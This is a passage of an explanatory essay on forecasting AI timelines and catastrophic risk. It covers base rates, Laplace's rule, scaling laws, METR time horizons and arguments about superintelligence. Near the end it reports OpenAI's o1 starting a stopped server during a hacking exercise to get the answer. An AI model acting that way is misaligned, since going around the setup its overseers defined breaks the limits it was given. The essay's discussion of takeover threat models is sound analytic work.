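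| AI systems to date | Chance that an incident kills 8 billion people | 0–0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

At least one of the figures for AI systems must be wrong, because a mean can't be higher than the highest estimate. Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and describes the extrapolation for AI systems, from past incidents to eight billion deaths, as tenuous.

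Even within a single class, the estimate depends heavily on how one counts. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant case, the base rate is 50%. But Freitas-Groff also counts other great apes as highly intelligent newcomers, and as far as he knows they caused no extinctions. Dividing the 50% by the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and dividing it by about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. Which figure to use depends on whether a superhuman AI would be more like a human or more like an average primate, and more fossils would not settle that.

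No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple count gives a zero probability that the next one will, which is far too confident. Freitas-Groff instead starts as if he had already seen half an extinction and half a survival. After *n* inventions without an extinction, this gives a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) for the next invention. Seven inventions would give about 6%, and 80 would give about 0.6%. Grouping inventions into a few broad categories therefore gives a higher risk than counting them one by one, even though the history is the same. The record is also biased, because nobody would be alive to count an invention that had caused extinction.

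Freitas-Groff weighted each estimate by how relevant he thought it was, then averaged them in two ways. The arithmetic mean of all the extinction estimates was about 3.75%, and the geometric mean was about 0.03%. The two differ because the highest estimates dominate an arithmetic mean, whereas very low ones pull a geometric mean down sharply. For 10% and 0.001%, for example, the arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. A single zero would reduce a geometric mean to zero, so he replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate.

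His prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes. The highest estimate is about 1,700 times the lowest, though both came from the same data. He gave the most weight to newly dominant species and the second most to known extinction threats. These two classes also disagree the most, with the highest and lowest arithmetic means in the table.

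Freitas-Groff concludes that the risk is too large to dismiss and that most of the reference classes do not support a probability above 50%. His estimates for AI control over resources were higher, from 5% to 60%. These results depend on assumptions as well as counts of past cases. To convert the effects of species into a fifty-year risk, he assumed that a superhuman AI would act faster than humans do and used estimates of computing speed to calculate how much faster. Data on past extinctions cannot confirm this assumption about how AI would work.

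### Forecasting something that has never happened

Forecasters face a similar problem in predicting when AGI will arrive. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. If no system has met this definition, there are no past successes to count. Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for estimating the chance of events with little or no record. It treats each attempt as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumes, before any trials, that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

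After *n* failures and no successes, the rule puts the chance that the next trial succeeds at 1/(*n* + 2). The chance that it fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance of *m* more failures in a row is then

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) × … × (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

Almost everything cancels, leaving (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

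The field of AI research dates from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If each year since then is a trial, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of AGI within ten more years is 10/81, or about 12%. But progress may depend more on computing power than on time, in which case each doubling of computing power might be a better trial. Suppose, for illustration, that there have been 60 doublings and that there will be 23 more in the next ten years, about one every five months. The chance is then 23/84, or about 27%. It is higher because 23 more doublings would increase the number of trials by more than a third, while ten more years would increase it by only a seventh.

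The estimate also depends on the starting date. A forecaster who thinks that serious attempts began only in 2000, because computers were too weak before then, counts 26 failures instead of 70. With yearly trials, the chance for the next ten years rises to 10/37, also about 27%. Laplace's rule doesn't determine which version to use, so the forecaster still faces the reference class problem when deciding what counts as a trial.

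Davidson applied Laplace's rule at the start of 2020, counting each of the 64 years without AGI as a failed trial, and got a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected this as too high. The rule gives a 50% chance of success on the first trial, so in 1956 it would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Hardly any ambitious research project succeeds that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. By 2026 trial length hardly matters, since the forecast for the next ten years is between 12% and 13% with all three lengths. But the forecast is still too high, because it started too high and 70 years of failures have not lowered it enough.

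Davidson addresses this by choosing a more realistic probability for the first trial. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses some general knowledge about research projects but nothing about how AI works. If the first trial has a chance of 1 in *N*, and everything else stays as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success within *m* more trials after *n* failures is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). Laplace's rule uses an *N* of 2, and Davidson's central choice is 300. With 70 yearly failures, this change lowers the chance of AGI in the next ten years from 12% to 2.6%.

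Davidson used reference classes again to choose *N*. One class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to develop. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. Other classes suggested different values, and he settled on a range from 100 to 1,000, though he called all of his arguments for it fairly weak. That range gives probabilities from about 0.9% to 5.6% for the next ten years.

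He then repeated the analysis with trials based on the number of researcher-years and on the computing power used for the largest AI systems. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% using calendar years, 8% using researcher-years and 15% using computing power. After combining the three versions and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he got about 8%. Other inputs he considered plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

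Davidson's 8% is less useful than his conclusion that the long failure to build AGI is weak evidence that it is far off. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, 70 years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1 in 370. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next decade must therefore base most of that confidence on a belief that the problem was extremely hard to begin with, or on evidence about today's systems.

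A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of Davidson's report for a wider audience, called the framework useless because a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson had already argued in the report that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over the total effort AGI might require, and need not be taken literally. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in sequence. These gave a much lower chance of success at first, but after a few decades they agreed with the simpler model within a factor of two. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but the choice of inputs is still just as subjective.

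The framework's bigger weakness is that it ignores most evidence, including what current AI systems can do. Davidson compares his forecaster to someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived. This person's forecast in 2026 would be the same however capable the best system was, as long as it fell short of AGI. In 2021, Davidson thought that ignoring this evidence made his near-term probabilities too high, because the systems of the time were far from AGI. Systems have improved a great deal since, so ignoring it may now make the probabilities too low.

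Davidson acknowledges that the framework is also insensitive to small changes in what counts as success. Larger changes in definition can move expert forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers, describes a large survey of AI experts. Their median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

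### The dispute over the outside view

Psychologists call a forecast based on similar past cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the present case an inside view. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that when people use both with equal skill, the outside view is much more likely to be realistic. They were writing about decisions in organisations, which have past projects to look back on. People who debate AI have since applied the term "outside view" to much less familiar cases.

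The economist Robin Hanson used the outside view to forecast a sudden acceleration of economic growth. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he argued that a few very rare innovations, such as those behind farming and industry, had each greatly sped up humanity's growth, and that another could follow. According to figures that Yudkowsky quotes from him, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years and that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that the next era's economy would double every one to two weeks. With only three past jumps, the forecast depends on how one extends the pattern. Dividing 15 years by each of the three earlier speed-up factors gives longer doubling times, between about three weeks and three months.

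A commenter on the forum LessWrong instead classed the idea of an AI-driven transformation with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well compare self-improving AI to the origin of life and the beginning of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on as before will look absurdly cautious. He called this exchange "reference class tennis". Whoever turns out to be right can say that AI resembled their examples, but nobody can use the classes to show beforehand that theirs is the right one.

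Yudkowsky objected most to using the outside view to end an argument. Hanson had warned that people who make exceptions for the present case usually do so to show off inside knowledge, which implied that their further arguments would only make the forecast worse. Yudkowsky thought the research on student essays could not support this advice, because those students had done many similar assignments and the next one was no more different from them than they were from one another. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many earlier draws, and thought agriculture and self-improving AI were too different from each other for the same reasoning to apply.

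Hanson answered in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's other arguments for years and had never tried to stop the discussion. He regards the difference between outside and inside views as a matter of degree. Outside views rely on visible features that people have found useful before, while inside views rely on more theoretical concepts and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to examine how well others had done when they reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". The request is fair because an unreliable theory is no better than a loose comparison. But Hanson and Yudkowsky never agreed on how to test their concepts against each other. Yudkowsky had already admitted in an earlier post, *The Weak Inside View*, that he did not know how to take the disagreement further.

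Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complained that people used “outside view” for unrelated methods, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He listed one well-known model of AI timelines among both the things people called outside views and the things they called inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. Sharing the term therefore gave the other methods unearned credibility from the good record of reference-class forecasting.

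Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term "outside view" and naming the specific method instead. He also separates reference classes from analogies, which can rest on a few cases with weaker similarities. By this standard, Hanson's growth eras and the comparison between AI and humans' effect on other animals are both analogies. Kokotajlo quotes a claim that people must use the outside view to predict an AGI takeoff because nobody has ever seen one. He thinks this is backwards, because a record of past takeoffs is what would make the outside view work.

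One reviewer of the essay thought permanently banning the term "outside view" went too far and suggested asking speakers what they mean by it. Another reader kept using the term to distinguish reasoning based on patterns from reasoning about mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his original version. With or without a ban, his main point still applies, which is that a listener can't judge an "outside view" forecast without knowing which cases, if any, the speaker counted.

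### When a base rate is informative

Base rates work best when there are many past cases and the process behind them is stable. With more cases, a forecaster can estimate the rate more precisely. If an outcome occurred in 3 of 10 cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If it occurred in 300 of 1,000, the interval runs from about 27% to 33%.

Even a large set of past cases can mislead if the process that produced them changes. Before 2007, American lenders had records of millions of mortgages, but many of these came from years of rising house prices. When prices fell, far more borrowers defaulted than lenders would have predicted from those records. Some forecasts about AI have a similar weakness. A developer can measure how often its current model misbehaves across millions of conversations and use that rate as a starting point for predicting the next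 model's behavior, but the old rate may be a poor guide if the training changes.

Forecasts of AGI or human extinction can't draw on many past cases or a stable process. Freitas-Groff still defends using reference classes for them as a way to begin a discussion. He answers the complaint about reference class tennis by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them shows which ones a person must rely on to get a high or low number. In his own exercise, the estimated risk rises with the weight given to humans' effect on other species. Two people who disagree about extinction can then argue about whether that comparison holds, which is easier than arguing about whether the risk is 4% or 0.03%.

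A base rate can also expose an error in more detailed reasoning. *The outside view isn't magic* suggests that base rates are mainly useful for revealing that a person is biased or that their model has left something out. The students could have learned from their past essays that something was wrong with their plans, even without knowing what.

Forecasters can use base rates in the same way to check how much evidence a confident forecast requires. Suppose someone starts with a 4% chance that AI will cause human extinction, near the top of Freitas-Groff's averages, and ends up at 95%. By Bayes' rule, all their further evidence must be about 460 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not. Someone who goes from 4% to 0.01% needs evidence about 420 times as likely if extinction is not coming as if it is. Both should be able to say what that evidence is. The evidence required also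 depends on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 0.01% needs no further evidence to stay there, but to reach 95% they would need evidence about 190,000 times as likely if extinction is coming as if it is not.

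## Extending measured trends

A forecaster can measure one quantity repeatedly, find a trend and assume it will continue, even without knowing what causes it. Babylonian astronomers, for example, could predict eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years long before anyone explained the cycle by the motions of the Earth and Moon.

A trend uses more information about the present case than a base rate does, but unlike a mechanistic prediction, it provides no information about when the pattern will break. AI researchers rely heavily on such patterns, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more computing power. Nguyen points out that these patterns typically hold only in settings close to those in which researchers found them, whereas the same law of gravity applies to a falling stone and the Moon.

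### Training loss

The most regular trend in AI concerns training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the average log score of the model's predictions for each next piece of text, so lower is better. Across many models, loss falls with the amount of computing used in training, *C*, roughly as

*L*(*C*) = *L*₀ + *aC*⁻ᵇ.

This is called a scaling law, and its second term is a power law. *L*₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, because text is partly unpredictable. Every tenfold increase in computing shrinks the rest of the loss by the same factor. Researchers estimate *L*₀, *a* and *b* from models they have already trained. Suppose that *L*₀ is 1.5, *b* is 0.1 and the current model has a loss of 2.5. Ten times as much computing would lower the loss to 2.29, a hundred times as much to 2.13, and ten thousand times as much to 1.90.

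Small models are cheap to train, so a developer can fit the curve before paying to train a large one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, released in March 2023. According to its technical report, it fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. Shortly after the main training run began, it used the curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code, and the forecast was very accurate. But OpenAI published the forecast only after learning the result, so outsiders can't tell whether similar forecasts had failed.

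### Why loss does not predict abilities

A forecast of loss helps a company decide whether a larger training run is worth the money, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. One reason is that tests often give no credit for partial improvement. Suppose a model must get ten independent steps right to solve a problem, and its chance of getting each step right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%. Its chance of solving the whole problem then rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A tester who records only complete solutions would see almost no progress and then a large jump.

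Researchers call such leaps emergent abilities, and some of them are products of the scoring. But less abrupt scoring does not always make performance predictable, as Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found for multiple-choice tests. A language model gives some probability to every possible continuation of a question, including many that are not among the listed answers. A tester looks up the probabilities of the listed answers, rescales them to add up to 100%, and counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest share. The following invented example shows what this can do to a smooth improvement:

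| Model | Right answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answers C and D | Rescaled share of right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2% | 1% | 1% each | 40% | Correct |
| Medium | 4% | 6% | 1% each | 33% | Incorrect |
| Large | 8% | 5% | 1% each | 53% | Correct |

The probability of the right answer doubles at each step, and a forecaster could easily have extended that trend. But the result goes from correct to incorrect and back to correct, because it also depends on how the probability of answer B changes.

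Schaeffer and colleagues looked for this effect in five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the compute used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed answers, this was true of only 40%. Marking answers as correct or incorrect weakened the relationship further. Using the Brier score instead helped less than one might expect, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong answers.

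These fluctuations do not simply cancel out over a whole benchmark. When a model shifts probability from one wrong answer to another, whether the mark changes depends on whether either was close to overtaking the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer separately. They found that these probabilities also usually rise with computing power, but that they varied by many orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer. It is unclear whether anyone can forecast them well enough.

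These models were small by frontier standards, with at most 13 billion weights, and many current tests ask a model to complete a task instead of choosing an answer. But Lourie, Hu and Cho found that the difficulty extends beyond one study when they re-examined published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). Performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Averaging over dozens of benchmarks gives clearer trends, but forecasters can't use an average to predict one dangerous ability.

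### METR's time horizon

Forecasters can measure ability directly and extend that trend, instead of inferring ability from loss. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The paper found that the time horizon at a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

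METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people, and has each model attempt the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). If *h* is 320 minutes and β is 0.6, for example, the 80% time horizon is about 32 minutes.

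In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released the previous November, a 50% time horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. It also gave three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend began. If *d* is the doubling time in days, the projected time horizon after a year is 320 × 2^(365/*d*) minutes:

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Projection for November 2026 |
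|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

All three projections start from the same model and assume steady exponential growth, but the highest is almost five times the lowest. Choosing where a trend begins is much like choosing a reference class. A longer record includes more models, but a shorter one may better reflect how developers build models now.

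The projection also depends on which tasks are used. METR had just expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, and more than doubled the number of tasks of at least eight hours. On the old tasks, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would have given a projection of 49 hours instead of 93. METR thinks the new tasks are better but probably measure a slightly different trend.

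In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If the starting value fell by the full 20% and the doubling times stayed the same, the projections would be about 15, 30 and 74 hours. In May, METR warned on its page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Two of the projections are far above that limit and the other is close to it, so METR could not have used these tasks to determine which of the three was right.

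Even below the limit, the results were hard to interpret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the three trends implied time horizons of about 7, 8 and 9 hours. METR's estimate was 11 hours and 59 minutes. The estimate from METR's private tasks alone was 7 hours and 11 minutes, which fits the projections. The difference came almost entirely from a few public tasks in machine learning research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks, and METR suspects that the gap shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

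Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Counting every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success would lower Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though it would raise the model's score. This is because failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross 50% at a longer task length. The time people need for each task is also uncertain. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

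METR also compared methods by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting how well each model would do on it. The best predictions came from assuming that success falls with task length at the same rate for every model. This comparison tests whether the curve relating success to task length predicts results on unfamiliar tasks, but not whether the trend will continue in future models.

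### Newer measurements

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

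OpenAI released Astra in early September, for which the January trends implied about 14, 24 or 49 hours. A 40-hour working week is closest to the fastest trend. This is some evidence for faster growth, but the comparison is imperfect because Opus 4.5 might not have scored 320 minutes on the new tasks.

Data from inside OpenAI suggest much shorter time horizons in everyday research. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data of this kind that METR's chart and forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

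Naam is right that a time horizon of a week on METR's tasks does not mean that a model can take over a week of an employee's work. METR makes a similar point, noting that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that the people it times know much less about a task than an employee would know about their own project. But OpenAI's figures are not a reliable measure of the trend either. The company warns that staff may have given agents different kinds of tasks as the models improved. If the tasks got harder, the success rate would understate the progress. The rate also varied by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs and serves models.

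The differences between kinds of work can be much larger than this. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because models perceived screens poorly. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. A forecaster who extends the software trend to such work assumes that progress carries over, which the chart doesn't test.

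### How errors grow in technology forecasts

Few AI trends are old enough to show how wrong such forecasts usually are, but other technologies have longer records. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested a simple forecasting rule on the past costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and beer. For each forecast, it took a date in the past, calculated the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost over the previous few years, and assumed that change would continue. It then compared the forecast with what happened. Using five yearly changes for each forecast produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

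Their rule treats cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of cost moves by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Next year's change starts from wherever the shock has left the cost, so shocks accumulate instead of fading. Let *m* be the number of past yearly changes used and τ the number of years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks, is

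(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*).

The τ inside the second bracket comes from future shocks. The τ²/*m* comes from misjudging the drift, because a small mistake about the yearly rate adds up over many years. The first factor allows for uncertainty about how large the shocks usually are. Taking the square root gives a typical error in multiples of the usual yearly shock:

| Years ahead | Using 5 past changes | Using 16 past changes |
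|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 |

The squared errors in the historical data were about twice what this formula predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to persistence, meaning that an unusually good year tends to be followed by another good one. After they adjusted the model for persistence, it matched the errors well for forecasts up to 20 years ahead, though they had chosen the size of the adjustment to fit those same errors. Costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast at the longest horizons.

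Farmer and Lafond's method gives a range of outcomes as well as a single figure. Solar panels had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year, and they expected this to continue. But they also gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. This comes close to an instrumented forecast, because thousands of earlier checks show how large the error usually is.

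Nobody has checked trend forecasts of AI capability on anything like this scale, and results for costs may not carry over to test scores. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen. A forecaster does not know in advance whether a young technology will belong to that group.

The comparison still gives a rough idea of how uncertain AI trends may be. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks. DNA sequencing improved fastest, and its typical yearly shock was a factor of about 2.3. If METR's time horizon fluctuated as much, the typical range around the projection of 37 hours would be about 16 to 85 hours, even with the underlying growth rate known exactly. That range includes the slowest projection and nearly reaches the fastest.

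In Farmer and Lafond's data, forecasts improved with more years of history, up to 16 years, the longest span they could test well. This favours using the longest record when the underlying rate is stable. For AI, the longest record gives a doubling time of 196 days, but the newer models METR has tested have improved much faster than that.

Adding a plausible cause to a forecast may not improve it much. Wright's law predicts a technology's cost from how much of it the world has produced so far, instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that it forecast costs only slightly better than the rule based on time, and that the two usually erred in the same direction, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. Agreement between AI forecasts based on dates and those based on computing power is also weak evidence, because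 the two will tend to agree for as long as computing power grows steadily.

### What a trend leaves out

Trends fail when the process behind them changes. AI may now be changing its own rate of progress by doing some of the research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated this at Anthropic and estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The evidence from OpenAI points to a smaller increase. OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, iXBT reports.

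A change of this size would greatly alter a forecast. If the rate of growth doubled just after the 37-hour projection, the time horizon a year later would be about 255 hours. If the rate halved, it would be about 14 hours. A forecaster can allow for both possibilities, but the trend doesn't show how likely either is.

Trends are also of little use for predicting abilities that AI does not yet have, because scores near zero have no slope to extend. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, thinks extrapolation works well only for tasks that models already do at a basic level. He points to a 2016 list of what AI could and could not do that omitted both programming and mathematics, which were prominent abilities by 2025. Economists made a similar mistake in 2013, when they assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer had specified in advance.

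These examples show that forecasters who looked only at existing abilities missed important ones, but the examples don't show when any particular missing ability will arrive. Erdil proposes reasoning instead from how difficult a task is, using estimates of the computing and data the human brain needs. He calls this approach more speculative, and its accuracy depends on whether the brain is a good guide to what AI requires.

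A trend also covers only what someone has measured. METR's time horizon measures whether a model completes a task, not whether it would lie to its user or refuse a dangerous request. There were no earlier measurements of the new failures that OpenAI's staff found while using its long-running model, so nobody could have forecast them by extending a trend.

An accurate forecast of a model's score still leaves open how much harm the model could do. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of about two hours, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of similar length and always failed on another third. Suppose a criminal wants to use such a model for an attack that would take a skilled person two hours. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of ten would almost certainly succeed. But repeating the attack would help only if it belonged to the remaining third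 of tasks, and the time horizon does not show which third it belongs to.

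## Predicting from how a system works

Asteroid impacts are Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a rare catastrophe that a theory can predict. In 2002, the astronomer Peter Brown and his colleagues studied satellite records of about 300 meteors that had exploded in the atmosphere over eight and a half years. They found that the number of impacts per year with an energy of at least *E* kilotons of TNT was roughly

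*N* = 3.7/*E*⁰·⁹.

By this formula, an impact of at least 5 kilotons happens about once a year, and one of at least 10 megatons about once in a thousand years. Ten megatons is a common estimate for the explosion that flattened a Siberian forest in 1908. The satellites had recorded no impact near that size.

An asteroid one kilometre across would release about 65,000 megatons, and the formula puts such impacts about three million years apart. Astronomers who count large asteroids with telescopes get a figure closer to 500,000 years. Extending the curve that far therefore gives an interval about six times too long, and astronomers can see the error only because they have a second way to estimate the interval.

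Several things make this forecast possible. Small and large asteroids come largely from the same population and follow the same laws of motion, so counting the small ones helps astronomers estimate the number of large ones. Small impacts are also common enough to count. An asteroid's energy depends on its size and speed in a known way, and craters provide a further check. Asteroids don't react to forecasts, and their population hardly changes within a century. Once astronomers have tracked an asteroid, they can often calculate decades ahead whether it will hit the Earth.

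Small AI incidents are common, but they offer little basis for predicting catastrophes. A chatbot that insults a user and a system that seizes control of a power grid may fail for unrelated reasons, so the frequency of one doesn't necessarily indicate the frequency of the other. Developers also change the process that produces failures with every new model. Predicting a catastrophe from how AI works therefore requires an argument that doesn't extrapolate from small incidents.

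### Predicting an outcome without the steps

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, gives an example of a prediction that doesn't require counting small cases. Suppose a weak chess player watches Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. On Kasparov's turn, the spectator can only guess the best move, and would make the same guess if the grandmaster were in that position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change the spectator's forecast of any single move, but it makes the spectator much more confident that Kasparov will win.

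Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up, and he would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of town. He only needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city.

Some readers thought this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One pointed out that a pinball reliably ends up in the hole at the bottom, though nobody can calculate its path and gravity isn't trying to achieve anything. Another replied that someone who knew the probability of every bounce could work out where the ball would end up without thinking about goals, whereas predicting that Kasparov will win also requires knowing that he is trying to.

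A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. The temperature is predictable, even though when the heating comes on depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. This reader also noted that people know Kasparov can beat ordinary masters because he has a track record of doing so. The chess forecast therefore relies partly on a base rate, and a spectator who had never seen his results would have much less reason to bet on him.

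### Easy calls and hard calls

*Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this idea to forecasting in general. Easy calls usually concern where things end up, and hard calls concern when and how they get there. Yudkowsky and Soares give two examples in a passage that Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* A lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, whatever numbers come up, and an ice cube in hot water will melt, although nobody can say where each molecule will go.

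They call predicting when dangerous AI will arrive a hard call. On the book's website, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they recall that the physicist Leo Szilard warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. They think predicting what happens to humanity once superintelligence exists is an easy call. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they compare it to predicting that the chess program Stockfish will beat them, which they can do without knowing what moves it will make.

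These examples depend on two kinds of reasoning. Stockfish wins because it selects moves that lead to a win. The lottery ticket loses without anyone aiming for that result, because nearly all tickets lose and the draw gives each one the same chance. Yudkowsky and Soares need both kinds of reasoning for their forecast about AI, and the second is weaker.

It is also unclear how reliable easy calls are. Quirk searched the book for the phrase and found about a dozen examples. Some have come true. In 1975, for example, one could have predicted that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. One failed. In 1972, anyone would have predicted that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane broke up in the air, but she survived. The book cites her case as a reason for hope. But Yudkowsky and Soares chose most of the successful examples after the outcome was known, so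 the list can't show how often easy-looking forecasts turn out to be right.

### Whether the argument applies to trained models

A forecaster can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game because he is trying to win, the rules define winning, and he is good enough to do it. A similar forecast about a trained model requires that the model pursue a goal, that the forecaster know the goal well enough to say what reaching it would involve, and that the model be capable of reaching it.

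Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a model to succeed at difficult tasks also makes it pursue goals, because persistence helps it succeed. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1. During a hacking exercise, the server it was supposed to attack had not started, and o1 found a way to start it so that it would return the answer. Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, agrees with much of their case but thinks that people and AI systems rely mainly on habit and only occasionally steer towards a chosen outcome. He does expect that a sufficiently advanced system with unlimited resources would steer all the time.

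A goal can also be temporary. If a model drops its goal when a task ends, a forecaster can predict the result of that task but not what the model will do over the following year. The forecast of catastrophe depends on goals that persist, or at least on a task long and open-ended enough to have the same effect.

The most doubtful premise is that we know the system's goal. Developers know what they rewarded during training, but they can't check what the model has learned to aim for. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict", and compare them to the human taste for ice cream. Aliens watching human ancestors millions of years ago could have seen that evolution favoured calorie-rich food, but they would probably not have predicted that people would come to prefer a frozen mixture of sugar and fat that did not yet exist. If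 they are right, nobody can forecast a superintelligence's success the way a spectator forecasts Kasparov's, because nobody knows what would count as success.

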